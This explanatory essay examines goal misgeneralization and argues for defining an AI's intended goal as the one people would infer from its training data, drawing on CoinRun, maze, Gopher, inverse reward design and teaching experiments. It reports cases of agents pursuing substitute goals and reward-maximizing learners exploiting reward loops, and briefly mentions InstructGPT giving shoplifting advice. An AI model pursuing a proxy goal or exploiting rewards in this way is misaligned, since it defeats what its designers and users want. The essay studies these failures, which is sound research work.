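# Defining an AI's intended goal by what people would infer from the same training data

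## How the same training data can fit several goals

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from training data, which may be labelled examples, demonstrations, or scores for its actions. Its designers usually want it to acquire one particular goal, the intended goal, but the data can seldom guarantee this. Often two or more goals fit the data equally well, so the system could acquire any of them and behave the same way in training. Such data are underspecified. The difference between the goals appears only in new situations. If the system stays competent there but pursues an unintended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

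That name makes sense only if one of the goals was the right one to acquire. The data fit the others equally well, so something besides the data has to make it right. One proposal, the human standard, defines the intended goal as the one people would infer from the system's own training data. A handful of experiments from 2021 and 2022 showed the need for some such standard. The agents and models they used are primitive now, but the question they raised is still open.

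### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what it does. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The paper's best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the attempt, and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

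The researchers then put the coin in random places. This is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of later use. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Pursuing "get the coin" or "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward throughout training, because the training set contained no levels with the coin moved. Such a level is a disambiguating test, a new case in which competing goals lead to different behavior.

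Even "get to the end" could mean either moving right or reaching the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, so one training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. The team guessed that the CoinRun agent learned to "move right" because that rule is simple and so easy to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) had already described the same mechanism in image classifiers in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They count every assumption built into a model, including its architecture, as part of its inductive bias.

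Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often at test, and more randomization helped further. One reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the project's first public version, read the plotted results as showing that the 2% change cut failures to about a third.

In CoinRun, the problem was largely a shortage of varied data. But the extra levels helped because the game's code rewarded reaching the coin wherever it lay, which means someone had already decided that the coin was the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), makes this dependence explicit. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. Suppose such levels make up a fraction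 α of training, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere, because failing in the distinguishing levels lowers its average score by at most α. They propose letting an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, this prevents training from settling on such a policy, but it requires a reliable reward for the true goal in the distinguishing levels. They leave to future work the case where the true goal is itself underspecified there.

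### Flights, lines and gems

Training data can fit several goals, as an example small enough to check by hand shows. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it is at night. The first time, Alice chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over one-stop flights at 4 (night) and 8 (day). The second time, she chose a non-stop night flight at 8 over one-stop flights at 5 (night) and 7 (day).

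Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with real weights of −1, −5 and −3. These weights predict both of her choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2, which describe someone who hates stops but likes expensive flights at night. Because the non-stop flight won both times, a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain the choices, which barely constrain the other two weights. An assistant that learns the wrong weights can book the flight Alice would like least from a new list.

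In this story we are told what Alice wants, so we know which weights are the intended ones. Langosco and colleagues also built a case where the intended goal is not stipulated. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then tested it in mazes that instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent could match either the colour or the shape of the original reward, and it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the path to the gem ran through the line).

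Whether that was a mistake depends on the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the other goal was intended, the same 89% shows good generalization with occasional lapses. In the 2021 version, the agent trained on a yellow gem, then chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it again went by colour. According to the write-up, inductive biases determine how the agent generalizes when the training reward has no straightforward generalization. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later reran the maze at scale in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and also made the judgement conditional.

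### "What's 6?"

Other cases leave much less room for argument. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in its prompt. In each, a person asks the computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, and the computer asks for the value of each before giving the answer. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

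When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the values it needed. It still asked a question when there were no unknowns. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after being told that 6 was 6. All ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Shah and colleagues attribute the second goal to the model.

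It is hard to imagine anyone defending Gopher's question about 6, so the example is a good contrast to the maze. The contrast is less clean than it looks, though, because the full prompt begins by describing the task. It says the computer can evaluate "linear expressions involving zero or more unknown variables" and gives the value once it knows all the variables. That covers expressions with no unknowns, so Gopher got a stated rule wrong as well as a pattern. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account for DeepMind, describes the set-up simply as ten examples with two unknowns each. With the examples alone, the case for the obvious reading would rest on readers' background knowledge, such as that people don't ask for the value of 6.

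### Where the definitions take the goal as given

Both 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization, and both definitions need an intended goal before they can start.

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained on a reward function R, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. They say goal misgeneralization occurs if, after a distribution shift, the agent gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function R′. They call R the "intended objective" and R′ the "behavioral objective".

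Most of the formal work goes into the phrase "acts capably". It compares two explanations of a stretch of behaviour τ. On one, τ comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and its probability is

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R),

summed over all candidate reward functions, where P(R) is a prior, the probability each candidate has before anyone looks at the behaviour. On the other explanation τ comes from a "device" that merely follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, with a matching sum over rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and the agent explanation gives the behaviour the higher probability on average. In a small grid world the method worked as hoped. A policy that walked efficiently to where the goal *used to be* came out as an agent with probability 0.9999, while one that had memorized a route and got lost scored 0.0674.

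The formal definition does not determine which goal was intended. It calls R the intended goal because R was the training reward. It also doesn't say what counts as low reward. This causes no problem in CoinRun, because the code still gives a reward for reaching the coin wherever it is. In the maze, however, the training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes had no yellow line. Nobody can call the agent's reward low there until someone decides how much reward a red line and a yellow gem should each give.

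Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt, would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The capability requirement improves the definition by excluding systems that could not have pursued the intended goal anyway. But the definition specifies the intended goal only in a parenthesis, as "given by scoring function *s*", the function that rates the model's performance in training. For Gopher, whose weights did not change during the task, the goal comes from the researchers'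 description, which is to compute the expression with minimal user interaction.

Some of the people involved saw the difficulty in the comments on Soares (2023), *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. One says that the "mis" is relative to the programmer, just as software "behaves incorrectly" when it departs from what its programmer planned. Another replies that the word suggests "some natural correct generalization" and would prefer a term that means only that someone dislikes the outcome. A third, who quotes the Langosco definition as "our definition", concedes that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is "generally sketchy", but says they know of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

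### Four things "intended" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "goal" in at least four senses, which can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

"Intended" can refer to the reward function as written, applied to new cases. This is the official reading in both papers, and it works as long as the code returns something sensible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where it fails. An engineer wants a robot that reaches a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that depends on a terrain classifier, but the robot then encounters lava, which the classifier has never seen. The classifier's output is meaningless, but the reward is still calculated from it, so the robot may drive straight into the lava. The written reward does assign lava a value, but no one would call that value intended.

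The intended goal can also mean what the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. Their model assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce behaviour she considers good in the environments she was thinking of. A robot should therefore treat two rewards as equally likely if they lead to similar behaviour in those environments, whichever one she wrote down. In their example, those environments contained no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that is indifferent to it remain equally credible, and a cautious robot avoids the lava. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the robot uncertain about which reward was intended. If the designer never thought about lava, she may have had no intention about it for the robot to infer.

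A designer's intention can also conflict with the training signal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the intended goal included harmlessness. But raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the model did what its training rewarded. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided, but they distinguish between what the designers want, the objective actually used, and the resulting behaviour. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* makes much the same three-way distinction.

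Neither scheme separates what a designer had in mind beforehand from what she would endorse on seeing the new case. Alice would immediately say that the robot should avoid the lava if she were shown it. Shah and colleagues give a similar example of a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on a user who always met her friends in restaurants. "Book restaurants" and "book what she prefers" fit that history equally well, but when the pandemic comes she wants a video call. Defining the intended goal as what she would endorse gives attractive answers, but somebody has to ask her about the new case, and her answer may depend on facts that a learner with only the training data could not have known.

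The remaining sense is what people would infer from the data, regardless of what the designer had in mind. To find this out, one could show people the data the learner had, give them the new case, and ask what they take the goal to be. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this with a toy problem in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the classes, the last because the moons are smaller. The network learned to use location, whereas people typically use shape. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. They also warn that designers do not always want a network to agree with people. In medicine, for example, the aim may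 be to do better than human judgment.

The human standard treats this last sense as the definition of the intended goal, rather than just a common expectation. This has one practical advantage over the other three senses. In the maze, the written reward doesn't settle the value of the gem or the red line, and the designers declined to say which they meant, but anyone can show people a series of mazes with a yellow line and ask them which object to go for. Langosco and colleagues report no such test.

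## Theory: the case for taking the goal people would infer

The human standard takes its form from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Write D for the learner's training data and g for a candidate goal. A person who sees D should come to believe in each goal to the degree

P(g | D) ∝ P(D | g) · P(g).

P(g) is the person's prior, and P(D | g), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if g were the goal. The sign ∝ means the products still need scaling to add up to 1. Under the human standard, the intended goal is the g with the highest P(g | D).

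These probabilities are a person's, not the learner's, and the formula doesn't include what the designer had in mind. It also doesn't specify which person to ask, how to show them the data, or what to do when two goals are almost equally probable. Most of the objections concern those gaps.

### The maze in numbers

The agent described earlier trained on yellow lines and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The example below is limited to two candidate goals, "reach the line" and "reach the yellow object", and all its numbers are invented.

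Suppose the reward is slightly unreliable, arriving 99% of the time when the agent reaches the right thing and 1% of the time when it reaches the wrong one. In each of 100 training mazes, the agent reaches a yellow line and gets a reward. The probability of these results is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37, whether the intended goal is to reach yellow things or to reach lines. Since the likelihoods are equal, which goal is more probable depends only on the prior.

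Adding one maze in which the agent reaches a yellow gem and gets no reward multiplies the odds in favour of "line" by 99, because this outcome has a probability of 0.99 under "line" and 0.01 under "yellow".

| | Belief in "line" at the start | After 100 yellow lines | After one unrewarded yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who favours shape | 80% | 80% | 99.7% |
| Learner that favours colour | 20% | 20% | 96.1% |

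The single gem overturns a prior that a hundred lines left unchanged. Real networks are not exact Bayesian reasoners and may need many such examples, but the human standard matters only where nobody has supplied them. There will always be such gaps, because designers can't think of every pair of goals that might diverge.

Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, makes the same point with a made-up word. She shows readers some red objects of one shape, calls them "thneebs", and asks which of two new objects is a thneeb. One matches in shape and the other in colour. She expects readers to go by shape, and reports that neural networks usually go by colour. She writes that such a network has made no logical error, and that nobody can prove the human assumptions correct. Logic alone won't justify favouring any prior, and the next section considers whether anything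 else does. The arguments here for the human standard start from the fact that people produce the training data and have to predict the results of training on it.

### Why would anyone draw a coin?

The likelihood of the training data under a goal depends on how the data were produced. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the rewards equally well if we ignore the fact that someone designed the levels. But a person looking at the levels will probably wonder why the designer would include a coin if the goal were only to reach the end.

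Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a designer who only wanted the agent to reach the right-hand end would add a coin one time in ten, for decoration, while a designer who wanted it to collect coins would have to add one. The coin's presence then favours "get the coin" by 10 to 1. This evidence counts only once across all 100,000 levels, because the designer made a single decision to include coins.

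By the same reasoning, the coin's fixed position is some evidence against the coin being the goal, because a designer who wanted the agent to fetch it from anywhere would probably have moved it around. Say that only one such designer in five would leave it at the far right in every level, whereas a designer who used it to mark the finish would always put it there. The comparison is now 1 × 1/5 against 1/10 × 1, which reduces the coin's advantage to 2 to 1. The coin is still the more likely goal, but only because of guesses about how designers behave, and a program that receives images and rewards has no basis for such guesses.

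These guesses are a sampling assumption, a belief about how someone chose the examples. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, set out what follows when the learner believes that a helpful and knowledgeable teacher chose them. The learner L weighs each hypothesis h by how likely the teacher T would be to show the data d if h were true. The teacher in turn prefers data that would make the learner believe h:

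P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) · P_L(h), and P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d).

Each line refers to the other, so the calculation starts with a learner who assumes the examples are random, then alternates between the two lines. Suppose a toy squeaks, and there is a 50% chance that it can also light up. The learner sees someone make it squeak and do nothing else. If that person was trying parts at random, the learner has found out nothing about the light and stays at 50%.

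A teacher who knows the toy has a light can show only the squeak, which leaves the learner 50% sure of the truth, or show both, which leaves the learner certain. If the teacher chooses each option in proportion to how sure it would leave the learner, she shows only the squeak one time in three. If the toy has no light, she can show only the squeak. The omission of a light is therefore evidence that there isn't one, and a learner who sees only the squeak should be 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75% sure that there is no light. Another round of the same reasoning gives 83%, and one more gives 87.5%.

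Bonawitz and colleagues tested this on 85 preschoolers, using a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and hid a mirror. An experimenter told 25 of them that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. Other children saw the same lesson interrupted because she had suddenly remembered something, saw her make the toy squeak as if by accident, or saw no demonstration. The taught children found an average of 0.72 of the three remaining functions and tried 4.0 kinds of action, while the other groups averaged 1.15 to 1.3 functions and 5.3 to 6.15 kinds of action. The children whose lesson was interrupted are the most informative comparison, because they heard the same words and saw the same action but had no reason to think the lesson was complete.

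The taught children were wrong, of course, since the toy did three more things. They had reasoned sensibly about a teacher who was holding something back. If the human standard includes this way of reasoning, it will treat the gaps in a careless designer's data as deliberate. People might conclude from the maze that only *yellow lines* count, on the grounds that a designer who meant lines in general would have included a red one. (The size principle, by which repeated examples favour the narrowest rule that fits, pushes the same way.)

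### Rewards as messages

One argument for the human standard is that designers choose training data expecting a learner to interpret the data roughly as a person would. The best evidence for this is *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), which examines whether people use rewards as incentives for the learner to collect or as signs that an action was correct.

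The two uses can call for different rewards, even in a simple task. Suppose a virtual dog has to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the garden. An owner who praises every step towards the house has made the route clear. But a dog that wants as much praise as possible should walk back and forth along the path for ever instead of going in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and anyone who meant rewards as incentives would avoid creating one.

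In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of them created at least one loop that would benefit the dog, by their own account of what a dog prefers. The researchers had expected one loop in particular, a six-step circuit that cut back through the garden. It gave the dog 1.20 on average, where the most generous response to a single move counted as 1.

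Ho and colleagues ran three more studies, each with 180 people training live algorithms, to test whether people would stop rewarding steps along the way once they saw a learner exploit those rewards. People taught the whole task to algorithms that treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct. They got reward-maximizing algorithms to stay on the path but generally failed to get them into the house, and still did not cut the rewards for the steps along the way. The algorithms that were better at maximizing reward were harder to train. Presenting the learner as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog made little difference.

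An agent that maximizes such feedback is therefore using it in a way that the people who gave it did not intend. To learn the lesson, the agent would need to infer what they meant to convey, which is close to what the human standard requires. However, these people were online volunteers training a cartoon dog, and the finding may not extend to professionals who write reward functions, because they know about reward loops.

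The results also concern how people give rewards, not how they interpret them. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) looks at the receiving side. It reports that people expect a punishment that carries a message but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss, and that people readily look for the message. Demonstrations seem to work in a similar way. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people systematically change how they perform a task when they are teaching it rather than just doing it.

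People do not all give feedback in the same way, though. Of the 39 people in the first dog experiment, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even a step backwards, although most of them had written beforehand that the dog should reach the house. A learner that assumed these 16 were rewarding correct moves would conclude that going backwards was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms that interpret feedback in light of the trainer's strategy, since for some trainers even giving no feedback is a signal.

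If training data are messages, goal misgeneralization is a failure of communication, because the designer understands the goal implicitly but has not conveyed it. Writing down the wrong reward is another form of the same failure. A single answer can be enough to convey the goal. In CoinRun, one could show the designer a picture of the agent at the coin and another of it at the far wall, and ask which deserves the reward. But this account assumes that the designer has a goal in mind. In the maze experiment, the researchers declined to say whether they meant lines or yellow things, and they may not have had either in mind.

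A related argument is that people can foresee and correct generalizations they share. Imagine a designer who wants an agent to go for yellow things. She notices that the goal in her mazes seems to be lines, so she adds some yellow gems. If the agent generalizes from the mazes as she does, she has fixed the problem before it arose. But if the agent has a different inclination, she can't tell from her own reaction what to fix. This is a good reason to want systems that generalize as people do, but a weaker reason to *define* the intended goal by what people would infer, because designers can also study an inclination they don't share and plan around it. For example, once they know that networks tend to favour colour, they can vary the colours.

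### A written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of the intended one. They compare this with ordinary conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

They score a route by adding up its features, such as time spent on grass, dirt or lava, each multiplied by a weight. Let w* be the weights that express what the designer really wants and w̃ the weights she writes down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes a robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃. In symbols, they assume that

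P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃),

where β stands for how good she is at writing rewards that lead to behaviour she would truly value there. Combining the formula with a prior over w* gives the robot a belief about what she wants. In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, and then pretends that someone has shown it β demonstrations of that behaviour.

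With no lava in training, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever proxy reward the designer writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the inference, and the robot's final belief about lava is exactly its prior. This is the same tie as in the maze, and inverse reward design has no human prior to break it.

The robot plans cautiously, drawing a sample of reward weights it considers plausible and picking the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Averaging over the sample would not make it cautious, because planning with an average reward ignores how uncertain that reward is. In simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, the cautious robot avoided it, even when its sensors had no category for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the same robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A person would avoid the lava and pick up the gold, because people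 know about both. Using the human standard should add the benefit of this knowledge, but only if the prior is good.

More evidence can shrink the gap. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. It assumes that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the likelihoods multiply. An environment with lava would give the robot evidence about the weight the true reward gives to lava.

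All of this work treats intent as a fact in the designer's mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise defines the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes, which the agent doesn't know, and treats the written reward as an approximation. If a robot using inverse reward design concludes that Alice likes lava, it is wrong about Alice. The human standard defines the intended goal as whatever people would infer, so there is no separate fact to check their inference against. The methods borrowed from this work therefore support the standard only as far as people's inferences are good evidence of what designers want.

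### The beliefs of someone who has seen everything

Nobody can read a billion training examples, though people can look at a few mazes. In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way round this problem. His first example is forecasting, where a dataset D contains past questions x with their answers y, and a second set, D\*, contains questions about the coming years. The usual method is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D\*. Christiano points out that this relies on a strange prior, which may favour models with the smallest weights or those the training procedure finds most easily. He would rather have the beliefs of a person who has updated on all of D.

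If D is small, one can hire someone to study it and make the forecasts. If D\* has too many questions for one person, that person can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate those answers for the rest. The network then never has to generalize from the past to the future, because the person has already done that.

When D is too big to read, Christiano adds a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions. A person judges how plausible Z is in itself, and how probable each answer in D would be if Z were true, looking at one example at a time. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, and a search looks for the Z that maximizes

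log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

This is the formula for the human standard written in logarithms, with Z in place of the goal. In CoinRun, "the coin earns the reward" and "the right-hand end earns the reward" would fit the training record equally well, so a person's sense of which is more plausible would decide between them. The scheme later became known as imitative generalization.

Some readers of the post doubted Christiano's claim that the generalization would come "entirely from human beliefs". They thought the network that imitates people would have its own biases, which might bring back the strange prior. Christiano replied that networks do well when their training questions are a random sample of those they will face. Another reader pointed out that a network could still give a disastrous answer so rarely that training would never catch it, and Christiano agreed that the method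 only guarantees good answers on average. These problems are serious for anyone trying to build the system, but less serious for the human standard, which only has to define the right generalization, not ensure that a network learns it.

Christiano's doubts about the person matter more here. Someone who has read a few pages of notes will forecast less well than someone who has practised on D for years, so he would give the person help, for example by breaking the judgement into smaller questions for AI models or by having two models argue in front of the person. Z could then be the size of a library. The resulting beliefs would be those of an assisted and idealized judge, and they might surprise anyone who had only looked at the data. A defender of the human standard therefore has to choose between ordinary people's answers and an idealized judge's. An experiment can collect the former, but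 the latter have a better claim to be right and can't be inferred from what ordinary people say. Christiano thought it quite possible that his approach would fail for "fundamental philosophical reasons".

### Can a person and a program have the same data?

The human standard relies on what people would infer from the learner's own training data, but no person has ever been in the CoinRun agent's position. A person sees a coin, knows that people want coins, and has perhaps played similar games. The agent gets only grids of pixel values and an occasional 10 points, so calling its conclusion a mistake seems to judge it by knowledge it never had.

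One reply is that, in the formula, knowledge of coins belongs in the prior, P(g), and guesses about designers belong in the likelihood, P(D | g). A person and a program can differ in both even when they are given the same data, D. A learner can also fail the human standard without being at fault, just as someone who has never studied French can mistranslate a French sentence.

I think that is right but incomplete, because it assumes everyone knows what D is. If people saw the pixel values printed as columns of numbers, nobody would infer anything about coins. When the same values are shown as pictures, the viewer's eyes and brain supply a coin, a wall and some enemies. If the coin were redrawn as a purple square, the agent's problem would hardly change, but people might well infer a different goal, since they would have lost their main reason to think the object matters. So there is no single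 goal that people would infer from D, because their answer depends on how D is shown to them.

Inverse reward design has a version of this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, a simple weighted sum of those values probably could not express the true reward. In that case, inference could not find the true reward because it would not be among the candidates.

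The most natural fix is to show people the data in the form the designer used to check her own work, which for a game means the pictures. That form is arguably what she thought she was providing. But this fix means accepting that people's answers draw on much that isn't in the training set. The problem is smallest where people and a model can receive the same words, as with a language model and a set of ambiguous sentences.

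### Whose inference?

Suppose the maze's designer is working on a robot that picks ripe lemons, so she cares about colour. Strangers who look at her mazes say the goal is to reach the line. By the human standard, that is then the intended goal. She will say she knows what she intended, and it is hard to disagree with her.

A defender can compare the data to speech. If the designer tells a driver to turn left when she means right, a driver who turns left has followed her instructions. Her words have a public meaning that doesn't depend on her private thoughts, and perhaps her data do too. This would be useful to a regulator or customer who has to judge a system without knowing what its designer was thinking. But it justifies a standard for what the data *convey*, and "intended" is a poor word for that. The other response is to tell the judges about the lemons. Their answers will then be closer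 to the designer's, but they will be using facts the learner never had, and with enough briefing, applying the human standard amounts to asking the designer.

A second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues makes the stranger's position look worse. Of the 64 preschoolers who saw the squeaking toy this time, some were taught directly, some watched the experimenter teach another child, some watched her teach their own parent, and the rest saw her squeak the toy for her own amusement. Children who watched another child's lesson found an average of 0.75 of the toy's three other functions, close to the 0.50 found by those taught directly. Those who watched their parent's lesson found 1.31, and those who saw the experimenter amuse herself found 1.00.

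The researchers' explanation is that a teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already believes, so a lesson for someone unlike you tells you little about what the teacher would have shown you. They could not rule out that the children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent. If their explanation is correct, it applies directly to the human standard, because designers choose training data for a neural network, and the people who judge the data are observing a lesson meant for the network. Those people have no grounds to assume that the designers would have chosen the same examples for them.

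The dog-training studies suggest that onlookers may be right to read feedback as an attempt to communicate. People in those studies kept giving the same kind of feedback to learners that plainly misunderstood it, as if any learner would grasp what they meant. Ordinary users who rate a model's answers may well do the same. An engineer building 100,000 game levels is less likely to, so I would put little weight on what people infer from the absence of an example in her data.

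### When no goal clearly wins

Taking the goal with the highest probability always selects one, barring an exact tie, even if its probability is low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who have seen the yellow-line mazes give 40% to "reach any line", 35% to "reach anything yellow" and 25% to "reach anything yellow or orange". "Reach any line" has the highest probability, so under the human standard the agent should go to the red line. But an agent with either of the colour goals would go to the yellow gem, and those goals have a combined probability of 60%, so the same people would choose the gem if asked where the agent should go.

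The problem comes from counting goals, because anyone can divide a goal into finer, less probable versions. It is safer to ask people about the disambiguating test and add up the probabilities of the goals that support each choice. Christiano's scheme allows this because his Z can state an uncertain belief, such as a range for some quantity, and the person then accounts for that uncertainty when making predictions.

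A 60% figure can also arise in two ways. A hundred people may all find the data ambiguous and each lean slightly towards the gem. Or sixty may be sure of the gem and forty sure of the line, in which case the result depends on who was asked.

Either way, a defender should probably accept that some training data have no intended goal, and set a threshold, say 90% agreement, below which the human standard assigns none. That seems the right outcome for the maze if people turn out to be divided about it. An agent that went for the gem would then not have misgeneralized. One could still fault it for acting as though the intended goal were clear, when it could have taken a cautious route or, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend for their robot, asked the designer.

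## Theory: is the human way of generalizing one bias among many?

Every learner has a prior, and the obvious objection to the human standard is that nothing makes the human prior special. This objection is much older than neural networks, and both philosophers and computer scientists have made it precise.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that observations alone don't determine which inductions to make, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains his argument step by step.

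A gemologist has examined many emeralds, all before some future time t, and every one was green. Her notes seem to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue.

Every emerald in her notes is therefore grue as well as green, so the notes support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". The claims conflict over the first emerald anyone examines after t, which should be blue according to the first claim and green according to the second. Since t could be any future date, and blue could be any colour other than green, infinitely many such claims fit her notes equally well.

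A rule against definitions that mention times would exclude "grue", but only for people who start with words like "green" and "blue". Goodman shows this with a companion word, "bleen", which covers blue things that someone examines before t and green things that nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as covering grue things that someone examines before t and bleen things that nobody does. For them, the rule would exclude "green" instead.

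Goals can be odd in the same way. The goal "get the coin in levels where it is at the far right, and run to the far right in all others" matches the reward in every level the CoinRun agent trained on. An English speaker would call that goal contrived, but it describes the trained agent's behavior fairly well.

### Four objects, three labels

The mathematical version of the objection relies on counting every possible rule instead of on strange invented words. Suppose a maze can contain a yellow line, a yellow gem, a red gem or a red line. Each object either earns a reward or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. In training, the learner finds that the yellow line earns a reward and that neither gem does. This leaves two of the 16 rules.

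| Object | Result in training | If the rule is "lines" | If the rule is "yellow lines only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Yellow gem | No reward | No reward | No reward |
| Red gem | No reward | No reward | No reward |
| Red line | Not seen | Reward | No reward |

A learner that expects a reward from the red line is right under "lines" and wrong under "yellow lines only". The reverse is true of a learner that expects no reward. Each scores one half on average over the two rules, the same as a coin toss. Different results in training would have left a different pair of rules, but those two would still have differed on the red line. Every learner therefore scores one half on average over all 16 rules.

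Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a similar example in which someone predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction, including perverse ones that always predict the opposite of the previous day's outcome. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

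Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the general result, which he first published in the 1990s. Let f be the true rule, d the training data, and Φ a learner's expected error on inputs outside d. If every possible f is equally probable, then for any two learning algorithms A and B

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B).

If there are two labels and all mistakes count the same, both sides equal one half. Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several methods on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. A second scientist who always picks the method that did *worst* on that data does just as well on average.

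### What the uniform average assumes

The result depends on the assumption that every rule is equally probable. Under this assumption, the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss, however many examples the learner has had. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who call this a universe "in which learning is impossible", and they argue that Wolpert has not justified assuming it. Wolpert now says he isn't advocating the assumption. He uses the uniform average to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another must rely on some belief about P(f), the probability that each rule is the true one.

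Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on an average. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. If people generalize in such a fixed way, their way can't be the best in every situation, but it doesn't follow that all ways are equally good.

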